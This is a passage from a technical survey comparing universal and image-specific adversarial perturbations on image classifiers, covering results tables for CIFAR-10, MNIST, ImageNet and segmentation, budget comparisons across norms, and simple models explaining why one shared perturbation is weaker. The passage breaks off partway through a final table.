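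Suppose a universal attacker has found (−8, +8) from other images on which the two pixel values interact in a similar way. Adding it to this image, which the attacker has never seen, also raises the loss by 4.0. The universal attacker succeeds because every update uses gradients at images that already carry the current perturbation. By the end, those gradients describe the loss near the edge of the budget, where the perturbation has to raise the loss. Shafahi and colleagues drew batches of 128 from a sample of 5,000 images, so 160 updates use about 20,000 image gradients, while FGSM uses one.

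Several results from Mądry and colleagues support this explanation. When they plotted the loss along each attack's direction, FGSM sometimes raised it faster near the original image, but PGD always reached a higher loss at the edge of the budget. As the budget grew, successful perturbations aligned less with the original gradient, and some pointed partly against it. Adding a small random step before FGSM lowered accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, even though the step carries no information about the image. A narrower version of the network kept only 27.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.8% under 20-step PGD, and Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resist single-step attacks better even without a defence.

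A more extreme case comes from ImageNet networks adapted to CIFAR-10. Çağatan and colleagues attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with FGSM at budgets of 0.25 and 1. Quadrupling the budget made FGSM much weaker on all seven networks, raising the accuracy left after the attack from between 19% and 38% to between 48% and 60%. PGD with a budget of 1 left at most 0.03% accuracy, so strong perturbations existed within the larger budget and FGSM overshot them.

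### Other networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The success of a universal attack on CIFAR-10 depends a good deal on the network. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a generator called UAN, which turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. The training loss compares the attacked network's original class for an image with the most probable other class. Once the label has flipped, pushing that image further doesn't lower the loss, so no single image can dominate. A penalty keeps the perturbation small.

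The attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks used perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm 4% of the image's, equivalent to a budget of about 10. The figures below are the networks' accuracies under attack on images not used to train the generator, converted from published error rates.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | UAN | 2017 algorithm | Data-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 79.9% |
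| ResNet-101 | 93.8% | 14.9% | 24.0% | 63.5% |
| DenseNet | 95.0% | 25.0% | 32.1% | 65.9% |

VGG-19 keeps more than twice as much accuracy as ResNet-101 under the generator's perturbations. Hayes and Danezis give no image-specific results for these networks, so the gap on them is unknown. If PGD reduced their accuracy to almost zero, as it did on the wide residual network, the gap would be roughly 33 points on VGG-19 and 15 on ResNet-101. The generator predates most of the better universal attacks, so some of the 33 points could come from its failure to find stronger perturbations.

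Universal attacks can beat image-specific ones when the attacker lacks the target network. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) tests attacks on CIFAR-100, again with a budget of 8, where the attacker has neither the target network nor any network trained on CIFAR-100. The perturbations came from three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets. Against VGG-16, a universal attack succeeded on 37.5% of images, compared with 29.9% for FGSM and 28.5% for a momentum attack. It also had the highest success rate on the other three targets, beating FGSM by 2.6 to 11.7 points. These results measure transfer, so they don't contradict PGD's lead when the attacker has the weights.

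### MNIST

MNIST budgets are much larger because the digits are close to pure black and white, and a person can still read them after changes that would ruin a photograph. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or 76.5 on the 0–255 scale.

At that budget, Shafahi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of LeNet, a small early convolutional network, from 99.3% to 5.7% with a single perturbation. The 2017 algorithm reduced it to 24.9%. Mądry and colleagues used FGSM at the same budget to reduce the accuracy of a different small convolutional network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

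The universal attack and FGSM therefore look about equally strong, but they were tested on different networks, and a 0.7-point difference is too small to rank them. On LeNet, the universal attack left only 5.7% of digits correctly labelled, so no image-specific attack could beat it by more than 5.7 points. A smaller budget would separate the attacks more clearly.

### Nine datasets with the same frozen layers

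Çağatan and colleagues extended their ImageNet tests to nine smaller datasets. In their main set-up, they froze the layers trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for each dataset, so the nine classifiers built from one network differ only in that layer and in the images they receive.

The next table gives accuracies for the ordinary supervised ResNet-50. The averages cover the same attacks as on ImageNet. PGD uses 40 steps and a budget of 1. FG-UAP's budget isn't stated, but it was probably at least ten times larger.

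| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Image-specific average | Universal average | PGD | FG-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 44.9% | 9.8% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Cars | 196 | 47.1% | 9.6% | 17.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 69.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 72.1% | 33.9% | 53.2% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
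| Caltech-101 | 101 | 90.3% | 44.1% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Flowers | 102 | 90.6% | 34.9% | 46.6% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.4% | 31.7% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Pets | 37 | 92.1% | 41.8% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% |

On average, universal attacks are weaker than image-specific attacks on seven datasets but stronger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They are also stronger on those two datasets for all seven self-supervised networks. This reversal comes from the choice of attacks in the average, because PGD, an image-specific attack, left less accuracy than FG-UAP, a universal one, on every dataset, including both CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10, six image-specific attacks each left more than 55% accuracy. Without those six, the image-specific average falls from 31.7% to 12.8%, below the universal average of 18.8%.

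The unequal budgets matter less than one might expect, because a larger budget could only lower PGD's figures to zero, and most of them are already there. If PGD had the same budget as FG-UAP, the gap between the two attacks would be between 17 and 20 points on textures, about 10 on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on Pets and under 2 on Aircraft, Cars, Food-101 and CIFAR-100. This assumes that PGD does at least as well with a larger budget, as a properly tuned version should.

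### After retraining every layer

Çağatan and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks, continuing to train all the layers on each new dataset. Universal attacks were then more often stronger on average than image-specific ones. They left less accuracy on seven of the eight networks for Aircraft, five each for Cars and CIFAR-100, four for CIFAR-10, and none for textures or Pets. These averages deserve little trust, because the supplement prints identical image-specific results under several different datasets. Readers also can't check which attacks produced the averages.

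Çağatan and colleagues also ranked the eight networks by how much accuracy each lost on ImageNet and compared this with the ranking on the datasets used for fine-tuning. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.88 for universal attacks and only 0.12 for image-specific attacks. They infer that vulnerability to universal perturbations persists after retraining, while vulnerability to image-specific attacks depends more on the retraining. The claim about universal perturbations is plausible, although eight networks are a small sample, but the claim about image-specific attacks rests on the averages that readers can't check.

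### The label that takes every image

Many of the universal results on CIFAR-10 are suspiciously close to 10% accuracy. The one-image version of GD-UAP left 10.00% accuracy on five of the eight networks with frozen layers, and FG-UAP left between 9.99% and 10.16% on five of the eight. On CIFAR-100, FG-UAP left between 0.76% and 1.06% on all eight.

A classifier that gives every image the same label scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, and exactly 1% on CIFAR-100. The most likely explanation for results near these levels is that the perturbation overwhelms the image and the network returns nearly the same label every time. A computational fault could also produce a constant label, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 would then be exactly 10% each time, and many of the results are slightly above or below that.

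This collapse creates a gap that depends on the number of classes. If a perturbation sends every image to class c, the accuracy left equals the share of test images that belong to c. With K equally common classes,

accuracy left = 1/K

If a universal perturbation makes a classifier assign every image to one class, the images that belong to that class are still classified correctly. An image-specific attack can perturb those images differently and reduce accuracy to zero. The resulting difference in accuracy is 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Under the universal perturbation, a medical classifier that only separates healthy from diseased scans would keep 50% accuracy on a balanced test set, even though its output would be useless.

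A universal perturbation can reduce accuracy below 1/K if it also moves images out of the class it pushes the others into. FG-UAP left 6.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one self-supervised network, BYOL, and the attack on MNIST left 5.7%. Such results are uncommon in these experiments. On the wide residual network, the best universal attack left 9.2%, slightly below the 10% that a constant label would give, so most of the remaining gap to the best image-specific attack on that network could come from CIFAR-10 having only ten classes.

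### Class count, image size and similarity

The number of classes can't explain the other differences. Aircraft, CIFAR-100, Food-101, Caltech-101 and Flowers all have about 100 classes, yet average accuracy under universal attacks ranges from 8.3% on CIFAR-100 to 65.1% on Caltech-101. On textures, FG-UAP left accuracy at 20.0%, far above the 2.1% that a classifier would get by always predicting the same label.

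Image size is a more promising explanation for CIFAR. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and researchers usually enlarge them to 224 by 224 for a network trained on ImageNet. The enlarged images are smooth and blurry, so they have little fine detail to interfere with a finely patterned perturbation. This would help a shared perturbation on almost every image. The universal attacks did poorly on texture photographs, which have fine detail all over.

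The data-free version of Fast Feature Fool offers a partial test because, with the frozen supervised layers, it should find much the same perturbation for every dataset. It left 13.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, but 44.0% on textures and 71.0% on Pets. CIFAR-10 photographs aren't especially easy to attack at their original size. In tests by Hayes and Danezis, a similar data-free attack left 64% to 80% accuracy on networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

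Enlargement is only part of the explanation, however. After Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the data-free Fast Feature Fool attack was 25.6% for the supervised network and as high as 71.1% for SimCLR. The mismatch between frozen ImageNet layers and CIFAR images probably contributes too. Separating the two causes would require testing the same photographs at several sizes with the same training.

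Universal attacks could also be weaker on small images, because an ℓ∞ budget allows many tiny changes to add up and a CIFAR image has only 3,072 values. Hayes and Danezis provide mixed evidence for this. With perturbations of the same relative size, their generator removed 63% of VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet, as predicted. But it removed 84% of ResNet-101's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85% of ResNet-152's on ImageNet, so the effect, if there is one, doesn't appear on every architecture.

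Similarity between images predicts the results even less well, because universal attacks are not consistently more effective when every image shows the same kind of object. They leave the supervised network with an average accuracy of 71.4% on Pets, which contains only cats and dogs, and 65.1% on Caltech-101, which has objects as varied as pianos and starfish. Universal attacks do remove most of the accuracy on Aircraft and Cars, but the classifiers for these datasets are right less than half the time even without an attack, so many of their correct answers may be close calls that almost any disturbance would change. Image-specific attacks are also unusually effective on these two datasets, which fits that explanation better than one based on similarity.

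## How the norm and the size of the perturbation change the gap

Because success rates cannot exceed 100%, two attacks can differ by only a few points in success even when one needs a much larger perturbation than the other.

### The extra length in ℓ2

The 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has enough data to estimate that difference for ImageNet. A random vector of length L in d dimensions extends only about L/√d along any one direction, including the direction from an image to its nearest decision boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat and lies at a distance ‖r‖₂, random noise has to be about √d · ‖r‖₂ long to cross it. For most ImageNet images, the required length is about 20,000. Dividing this by √d, which is about 388, gives the image-specific distance of roughly 50 mentioned earlier.

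An average ImageNet image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, which gives a sense of scale:

| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Share of the image's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest image-specific | about 50 | 0.1% |
| Universal (2017 algorithm) | 2,000 | 4% |
| Random noise | about 20,000 | 40% |

The universal perturbation is about 40 times as long as the image-specific one and a tenth as long as the noise.

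The factor of 40 is rough, mainly because nobody minimised the universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fixed its length at 2,000 in advance to keep it hard to see, and they say their algorithm doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that works. Universal attacks have improved a lot since then, so a shorter perturbation could probably fool as many images.

The figure of 50 is uncertain too, and other measurements are higher. DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, or about 95 for an average image, and those for ResNet-50 averaged about 73. These lengths would lower the factor to 21 for GoogLeNet and 27 for ResNet-50. DeepFool doesn't always find the shortest perturbation, so the true factors could be somewhat higher.

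The two lengths also refer to different shares of images. A typical image needs a perturbation of about 50, but the universal perturbation fools CaffeNet on 85% of images. To match that rate, an image-specific attacker must also fool the network on images that lie further from a boundary. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of about 128 left a ResNet-50 with 1.9% accuracy, so 128 was more than enough to reach 85% there. A universal perturbation of 2,000 is 16 times as long. For the universal perturbations of 2017, a factor between 15 and 40 seems reasonable, and it would be lower for the best possible ones.

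The gap between universal perturbations and random noise also varies. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Waris Radji repeated the experiment with VGG-11 on VOC2012, a collection of photographs in 20 classes. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 fooled the network on 40% of validation images. Random noise had to be five times as long to match it, compared with ten times in the original experiment. Radji computed the perturbation from only 1,000 images, a tenth of the original number, which probably weakened it.

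### The extra budget in ℓ∞

A strong image-specific attack needs an ℓ∞ budget much smaller than 2, so the gap is larger than the factor of five between the budgets of 10 and 2 that Shafahi and colleagues compared.

On the ResNet-50 that Benz and colleagues attacked, the universal perturbation with a budget of 10 caused 91.9% misclassification. PGD, an image-specific attack, caused 86.3% with a budget of 0.3 and 99.5% with a budget of 1, so the universal attack used 10 to 33 times the budget PGD would have needed for the same result. The ratio is similar on CIFAR-10, though the figures come from two different networks. A universal attack needed a budget of 14.9 to make a ResNet-20 mislabel three quarters of its images, while the typical image needed about 0.5 to 0.8 on a ResNet-56. The ratio is between 19 and 30, and it would be somewhat lower if both figures referred to three quarters of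 the images.

These factors assume that the attacker can feed fractional pixel values to the network. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so an attacker who has to save the image can't use a budget of 0.3. The smallest change that attacker can make is 1, so the factor on ResNet-50 is at most 10.

### The two budgets of the 2017 paper

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on six networks under both norms. These are the fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images:

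| Network | ℓ2, budget 2,000 | ℓ∞, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The ℓ∞ perturbations fooled more images on CaffeNet and VGG-F, the two shallowest networks, and the ℓ2 perturbations fooled more on the other four. An image-specific attack with either budget would fool nearly every image, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the fooling rate in the table. On VGG-16 the gap is about 10 points in ℓ2 and 22 in ℓ∞, while on CaffeNet it is about 14 in ℓ2 and 7 in ℓ∞.

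The two budgets aren't equivalent, so comparing them doesn't show that one norm suits universal attacks better. Each permits perturbations that the other rules out. A perturbation of ±10 at every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 3,900, so a length of 2,000 spread evenly allows only about ±5 per value. But the ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation. A length of 2,000 is enough for ±20 over a square of about 58 by 58 pixels if the rest of the image stays unchanged, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

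Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators under the same two budgets. Their ℓ2 perturbation for VGG-16 has a bird-like pattern in the top left corner, while their ℓ∞ perturbations spread over the whole image. The ℓ2 perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 93.9% of images and VGG-19 on 94.9%, compared with 83.7% and 80.1% for the ℓ∞ perturbations. The generator architecture also differed between the two norms, so the norm may not explain the whole difference.

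In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested which parts of a universal perturbation are most effective. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ten groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds and trucks, and always aimed for one particular wrong class. They limited the perturbations to about 1,530 in ℓ2 or 8 in ℓ∞. They then cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation and tested every square on its own. The most effective squares contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as a bird's head. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the weak squares had about the same norm as the strong ones, but under the ℓ2 limit they had smaller norms, as expected when every change counts toward one total.

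An ℓ∞ attacker can fill those weak areas without weakening the perturbation elsewhere, and doing so helped a little. The whole perturbation became less effective when Park and colleagues blanked out the weak squares or replaced them with copies of the strongest one, though they don't know why.

In these experiments, ten steps of image-specific PGD moved every image into the target class, while a universal perturbation with the same budget moved only some. The ℓ2 budget was 1,530, about three quarters of the 2017 paper's, so a gap remains even at a budget this large when the attacker needs a particular label.

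### How success rises with the budget

Ideally, one would measure how the gap changes with the maximum perturbation size by running both attacks on the same classifier at many sizes. Poursaeed and colleagues ran a similar experiment on FCN-8s, a standard segmentation network, using Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Segmentation networks label every pixel instead of the whole image.

They measured the untargeted attacks by mean IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over all classes. A lower mean IoU means a stronger attack. For the targeted attacks, they chose one false label map and measured the share of pixels whose predicted label matched it.

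| ℓ∞ budget | Mean IoU, universal | Mean IoU, image-specific | Target reached, universal | Target reached, image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8% | 6.9% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Both attacks get stronger as the allowed perturbation grows, and the gap between them narrows. In the targeted test, the gap falls from 7.5 percentage points to 4.2 and then to 1.0. An older universal attack, which builds its perturbation step by step without a generator, reached the target on 80.3%, 91.0% and 96.3% of pixels at the same three sizes, so the universal results don't depend much on the method.

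In the untargeted results, the universal perturbation needs a budget of 20 to bring the mean IoU down to 2.1%, twice the 10 that the image-specific one needs. This factor of two is far below the factors of 10 to 33 found on ResNet-50. One likely reason is that the image-specific perturbations came from a generator, which is a weaker attack than PGD. Street scenes also resemble one another much more than ImageNet photographs do, with the road at the bottom and the sky at the top, so using one perturbation for all images may weaken the attack less.

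All three budgets are too large to show where the gap is widest. For classification, the ResNet-50 results show that it is widest at a budget of about 1 or below. PGD already causes 99.5% misclassification at a budget of 1, so larger budgets can widen the gap by at most half a percentage point.

The size of the widest gap is harder to estimate, because Benz and colleagues didn't test universal perturbations at a budget of 1. This ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ImageNet images without any attack and 91.9% under the universal attack at a budget of 10. If the rate rose in a straight line between those points, it would be about 31% at a budget of 1, and the gap would be 69 points, compared with 8 at a budget of 10. The rate may well rise faster at first, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report for the universal fooling rate on CaffeNet, and the widest gap would then be smaller than 69 points.

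By the same reasoning, the ℓ2 gap on the network that Çağatan and colleagues attacked must be close to its widest at a budget of about 128 or less, far below the usual budget of 2,000 for universal attacks.

Published curves for universal perturbations may also be too low at some budgets. For the CaffeNet curve, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation at a length of 2,000 and then scaled it up or down for the other lengths. The best direction at a length of 500 may not be the best at 2,000, so a new search at each length might find a stronger perturbation. Scaling a perturbation up still makes it stronger, as Park and colleagues confirmed for targeted ones, even on a network they had not used to compute it.

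### Changing only a few pixels

Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the attacker may change every pixel but can't change most of them by much. A sparse attack changes only a small number of pixels but may give them any colour. Its budget is the number of pixels changed, often called the ℓ0 norm.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a sparse random-search attack that needs the network's output scores but not its weights. The attack first picks a random set of pixels and gives them random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the change only if it lowers the score of the correct class relative to the strongest wrong one. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

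With 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, this image-specific random search attack succeeded on 97.6% of the ImageNet pictures that VGG-16 had labelled correctly and 94.6% of those that ResNet-50 had. With 150 pixels it succeeded on all of them. A version of PGD adapted to sparse changes did worse at 50 pixels, even though it used the networks' weights. Counting images that the networks already got wrong, VGG-16 misclassified 87.0% of images under PGD and 98.2% under random search, while ResNet-50 misclassified 81.2% and 95.8%. Gradients are less useful here because the attacker has to choose which pixels to change, and each pixel is either changed or left alone. PGD is therefore a poor substitute for the strongest image-specific attack when the budget limits the number of changed pixels.

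These perturbations change very few pixels but are large in the other norms. Fifty pixels have 150 colour values, and changing each by 255 would give an ℓ2 length of about 3,100. Croce and colleagues didn't test a universal version with scattered pixels, so their results don't show how much weaker it would be than the image-specific attack.

### Patches and frames

They did test both universal and image-specific attacks with patches (small squares placed on the image) and frames (strips along its border). All the attacks in the next table target a particular wrong class. "With weights" means the attacker used the network's gradients, and "scores only" refers to the best random search designed for that shape, which is Patch-RS for patches and Frame-RS for frames.

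| Attack | Pixels changed | VGG-16, with weights | ResNet-50, with weights | VGG-16, scores only | ResNet-50, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific patch, 40×40 | 1,600 | 99.4% | 94.8% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Universal patch, 50×50 | 2,500 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Image-specific frame, 3 pixels wide | 2,652 | 100% | 100% | 65.7% | 88.0% |
| Universal frame, 6 pixels wide | 5,232 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 55.5% | 65.3% |

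When the attacker had the model's weights, a universal patch needed about 1.6 times the area of an image-specific patch to match its success rate, and a universal frame with about twice the area of an image-specific frame came within a percentage point of its success rate. ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of pixels changed, so if the average change per pixel were the same, the factors in that norm would be about 1.25 and 1.4. These factors are far smaller than those for perturbations spread over the whole image. They are also rough, because all the success rates are high and Croce and colleagues didn't shrink either kind of attack to the smallest size that works.

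In the patch comparison, the universal attacker had a harder task than the patch areas alone indicate. The image-specific attacker chose the best position for the patch on each image. Each universal patch had to work regardless of position, because Croce and colleagues tested it at 100 random positions on each of 500 images.

Patches and frames probably lose so little because they replace the pixels they cover. The network receives the same 2,500 pixels whichever image the patch is on, and the attacker can make their colours as strong as they like. An ordinary universal perturbation is added to the image, so every pixel the network receives still depends mostly on the original image. The drawback of a patch is that anyone who looks at the image can see it.

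The gap is larger when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. On ResNet-50, success fell from 55.6% with image-specific patches to 30.4% with universal ones, and from 88.0% to 65.3% for frames, even though the universal patches and frames were larger. The search effort also differed. The image-specific attacker could make up to 50,000 queries for each image, while the universal attacker had 100,000 steps in total, each tested on a batch of 30 images.

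Success rates also varied widely between target classes around the 30.4% average. Universal patches made ResNet-50 classify 92.5% of images as "digital clock" but none as "colobus", a kind of monkey. A universal patch for colobus almost certainly exists, because the attack that used the model's weights averaged 94.9% over ten classes, so every class must have reached at least 49%. If those were the same ten classes, the failure on colobus came from the search rather than from the requirement that one patch work on all images.

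## Why one perturbation for many images is weaker

A linear classifier with two classes shows the cost of sharing a perturbation in its simplest form. Suppose the classifier computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b

and labels a picture "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, whatever the picture shows. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the strongest push follows the signs of the weights, as in FGSM.

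An image-specific attacker subtracts ε · sign(w) from each 3 and adds it to each 7, so every picture moves towards the boundary. A universal attacker has to apply the same perturbation to every picture. Subtracting ε · sign(w) moves the 3s towards the boundary but the 7s further away, so no 7 changes its label. The fooling rate therefore can't exceed the share of pictures labelled "3", which is about half in a balanced dataset.

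Suppose four pictures have scores of +1, +3, −1 and −3. If the budget allows the score to change by 2, the image-specific attacker changes two labels and the universal attacker changes one. If it allows a change of 4, the image-specific attacker changes all four labels and the universal attacker changes two. The universal attacker can't change more than two labels even with a larger budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error to 99%. A single shared perturbation, however large, could raise it only to about 50%.

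Both attackers perturb images along the same line here, so the universal attack is weaker only because it must use the same sign for every image.

### More classes and uneven boundaries

The limit is much less severe with many classes. A linear classifier with K classes computes a score s_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k for each class, and a shared perturbation v adds w_k·v to the k-th score of every picture. Let c be the class whose score rises the most. Pictures already labelled c keep their label, because no other score rises as much. In every other picture, c's score rises relative to the rest, so a large enough multiple of v changes the label to c.

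With K equally common classes, the fooling rate for a linear classifier can therefore be at most 1 − 1/K, for the same reason that a network giving every image the same label is still right on 1/K of them. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 99.9%.

Universal perturbations often affect deep networks in much this way, even though the networks are not linear. Mummadi and colleagues attacked an undefended network on 200 ImageNet classes, and the network gave nearly all the perturbed images the same wrong label, although the attack had not aimed for any particular one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found several such labels on GoogLeNet. They drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received, and the arrows formed separate clusters, each pointing mainly at one label. They suspect that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible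 images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

With 1,000 classes, sharing one perturbation across images barely lowers the highest fooling rate an attacker could reach, but the perturbation must be larger to reach a given rate. An image-specific attacker can push each image into whichever of the 999 wrong classes is closest, while a universal perturbation sends most images to the same few classes, which for many images are farther away than the closest wrong class.

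An uneven boundary can remove the limit, even with two classes. For example, a classifier could sort pictures by average brightness into bands 10 units wide and label the bands alternately "A" and "B". Adding 10 to every pixel value would then change the label of every picture, except possibly those with pixels too close to the maximum of 255 to rise by 10.

### Images that need different perturbations

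Images also differ in which pixels an attacker should change. Mummadi and colleagues describe a "competition" between images, in which each one requires a different change to the shared perturbation and the budget is too small for all of these changes.

A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the budget is small enough for the loss to rise in a straight line, the budget is in ℓ2, and the loss is equally steep for all N images. Let gᵢ be the direction of steepest increase for image i, scaled to length 1. The best shared direction is the average of these vectors, and the average rise in loss, as a fraction of what image-specific attacks would achieve, is

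‖ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N ‖₂

If all the directions are at right angles to one another, a perturbation shared among N images keeps a fraction 1/√N of its effect. Sharing it among four images then halves its effect, and sharing it among 10,000 leaves 1%. If two images need exactly opposite perturbations, the fraction is zero.

Even slight similarity between the images' directions makes a large difference. When every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of ρ, the fraction approaches √ρ as the number of images grows. A similarity of 0.01 keeps the fraction from falling below 10%, however many images share the perturbation.

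Under an ℓ∞ budget, a universal attack has to change each pixel value in the same direction for every image. If the loss is equally sensitive to every pixel value and the direction is right for a share p of an image's values, the loss rises by 2p − 1 times as much as it would under an image-specific attack. Being right on 55% of the values gives only 10% of the image-specific rise, because the 45% that are wrong cancel most of the gain.

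The same reasoning applies roughly to ℓ2 lengths on ImageNet, where the universal perturbations of 2017 were 15 to 40 times as long as image-specific ones. If the boundaries were flat, the cosine between the universal perturbation and the shortest path to a typical image's boundary would be about 0.07 for a factor of 15 and 0.025 for a factor of 40. The cosine for a random vector is typically about 0.0026 in magnitude, so a universal perturbation needs only weak alignment with each image's shortest path to do far better than noise.

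Capping each image's loss, as many universal attacks do, keeps a few images from dominating this competition.

The competition also limits what kind of change a universal perturbation can make. Mummadi and colleagues compared a universal and an image-specific perturbation for the same street scene, both meant to make a segmentation network output the segmentation of a different scene. The image-specific perturbation added traces of the false scene, such as vegetation, and also weakened edges in the real one, such as the tops of windowsills. The universal perturbation could only add, because a pattern that cancels an edge in one picture draws a new edge in another. Its traces of the false scene were stronger, which compensated for this. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. The comparison comes from one network, which they had trained to resist attacks, but the reasoning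 doesn't depend on the network.

### From one image to a group

An attacker could also compute one perturbation for every two images, or for every eight. Mummadi and colleagues divide d images into groups of s and let each group share a perturbation. Writing ρ⁽ˢ⁾ for the highest average loss that the attacker can cause with groups of size s, they show that

ρ_adv = ρ⁽¹⁾ ≥ ρ⁽²⁾ ≥ ρ⁽⁴⁾ ≥ ρ⁽⁸⁾ ≥ … ≥ ρ⁽ᵈ⁾ ≥ ρ_uni

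This chain of inequalities fills in the steps between image-specific and universal risk. The proof compares each group size with the next. If an attacker has found the best perturbation for a group of eight images, they can split the group into two groups of four and use that perturbation on both without changing the loss. The attacker can therefore do at least as well with groups of four as with groups of eight, and may do better because each group of four can have its own perturbation.

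The argument requires each larger group to consist of two complete smaller ones. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best, or nearly the best, perturbation for each group. A real attack might fail to find a good perturbation for small groups and so appear to improve as the groups get larger.

The last step, from ρ⁽ᵈ⁾ to ρ_uni, has a different cause. When all d images share one perturbation, the attacker has fitted it to those images, but a universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

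For the linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate the fooling rate for every group size. Suppose the attacker groups the pictures at random and has a budget large enough to push any picture across the boundary. In each group, the attacker fools the classifier on whichever class has more pictures. With groups of two, half the groups contain two pictures of the same class, and the fooling rate is 100%. The other half contain one of each, and the rate is 50%, so the average is 75%.

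| Pictures sharing a perturbation | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 16 | 60% |
| 64 | 55% |
| all | 50% |

Half of the total loss comes from going from one picture to two. A network with many classes and curved boundaries would have a different curve, but that curve could also only fall as pictures are added.

### A small shared subspace

The boundaries near different images must have related orientations. If they were unrelated, a universal perturbation on ImageNet would have to be about as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier, roughly 20,000 in ℓ2, but one a tenth as long is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the orientations are related on CaffeNet.

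For each validation image they computed the shortest perturbation that changes the label. This vector meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it records which way the boundary faces. They scaled every vector to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖₂ ]

A singular value decomposition of N ranks the directions that its columns have most in common and gives each a singular value that measures its weight. All the columns lie on one line for a two-class linear classifier, so only one singular value is nonzero. The values decline slowly when the columns are random and unrelated. They declined quickly on CaffeNet, so a few directions account for much of what the columns contain.

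They then tested whether these directions matter to an attacker. They picked a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 directions, less than 0.1% of the available dimensions, and scaled it to an ℓ2 length of 2,000. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images left out of the decomposition. A random vector of the same length from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

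If each image had a single flat boundary nearby, a random vector would point away from that boundary half the time, so it could fool the network on at most 50% of images on average. Against that limit, 38% is higher than it may look. Most of the improvement from 38% to 85% comes from choosing, within the subspace, a direction that suits many images at once, although the optimised perturbation doesn't have to lie entirely in the subspace.

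### Building a universal perturbation from the shared direction

An attacker can use the most important singular direction as a universal perturbation. In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (2020), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues did this with three image-specific attacks: the plain gradient, FGSM and DeepFool. They computed one attack direction for each of 64 images, scaled the directions to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and took its top singular vector. On CIFAR-10, the singular values fell off similarly for all three attacks, so the shared directions are not specific to DeepFool.

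The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet for perturbations whose ℓ2 length was 4% or 14.2% of an average image's. The last row shows results for the 2017 algorithm, run on the same 64 images.

| Source of the direction | VGG-16, 4% | VGG-16, 14.2% | ResNet-50, 4% | ResNet-50, 14.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12% | 34% | 10% | 28% |
| FGSM | 10% | 31% | 9% | 24% |
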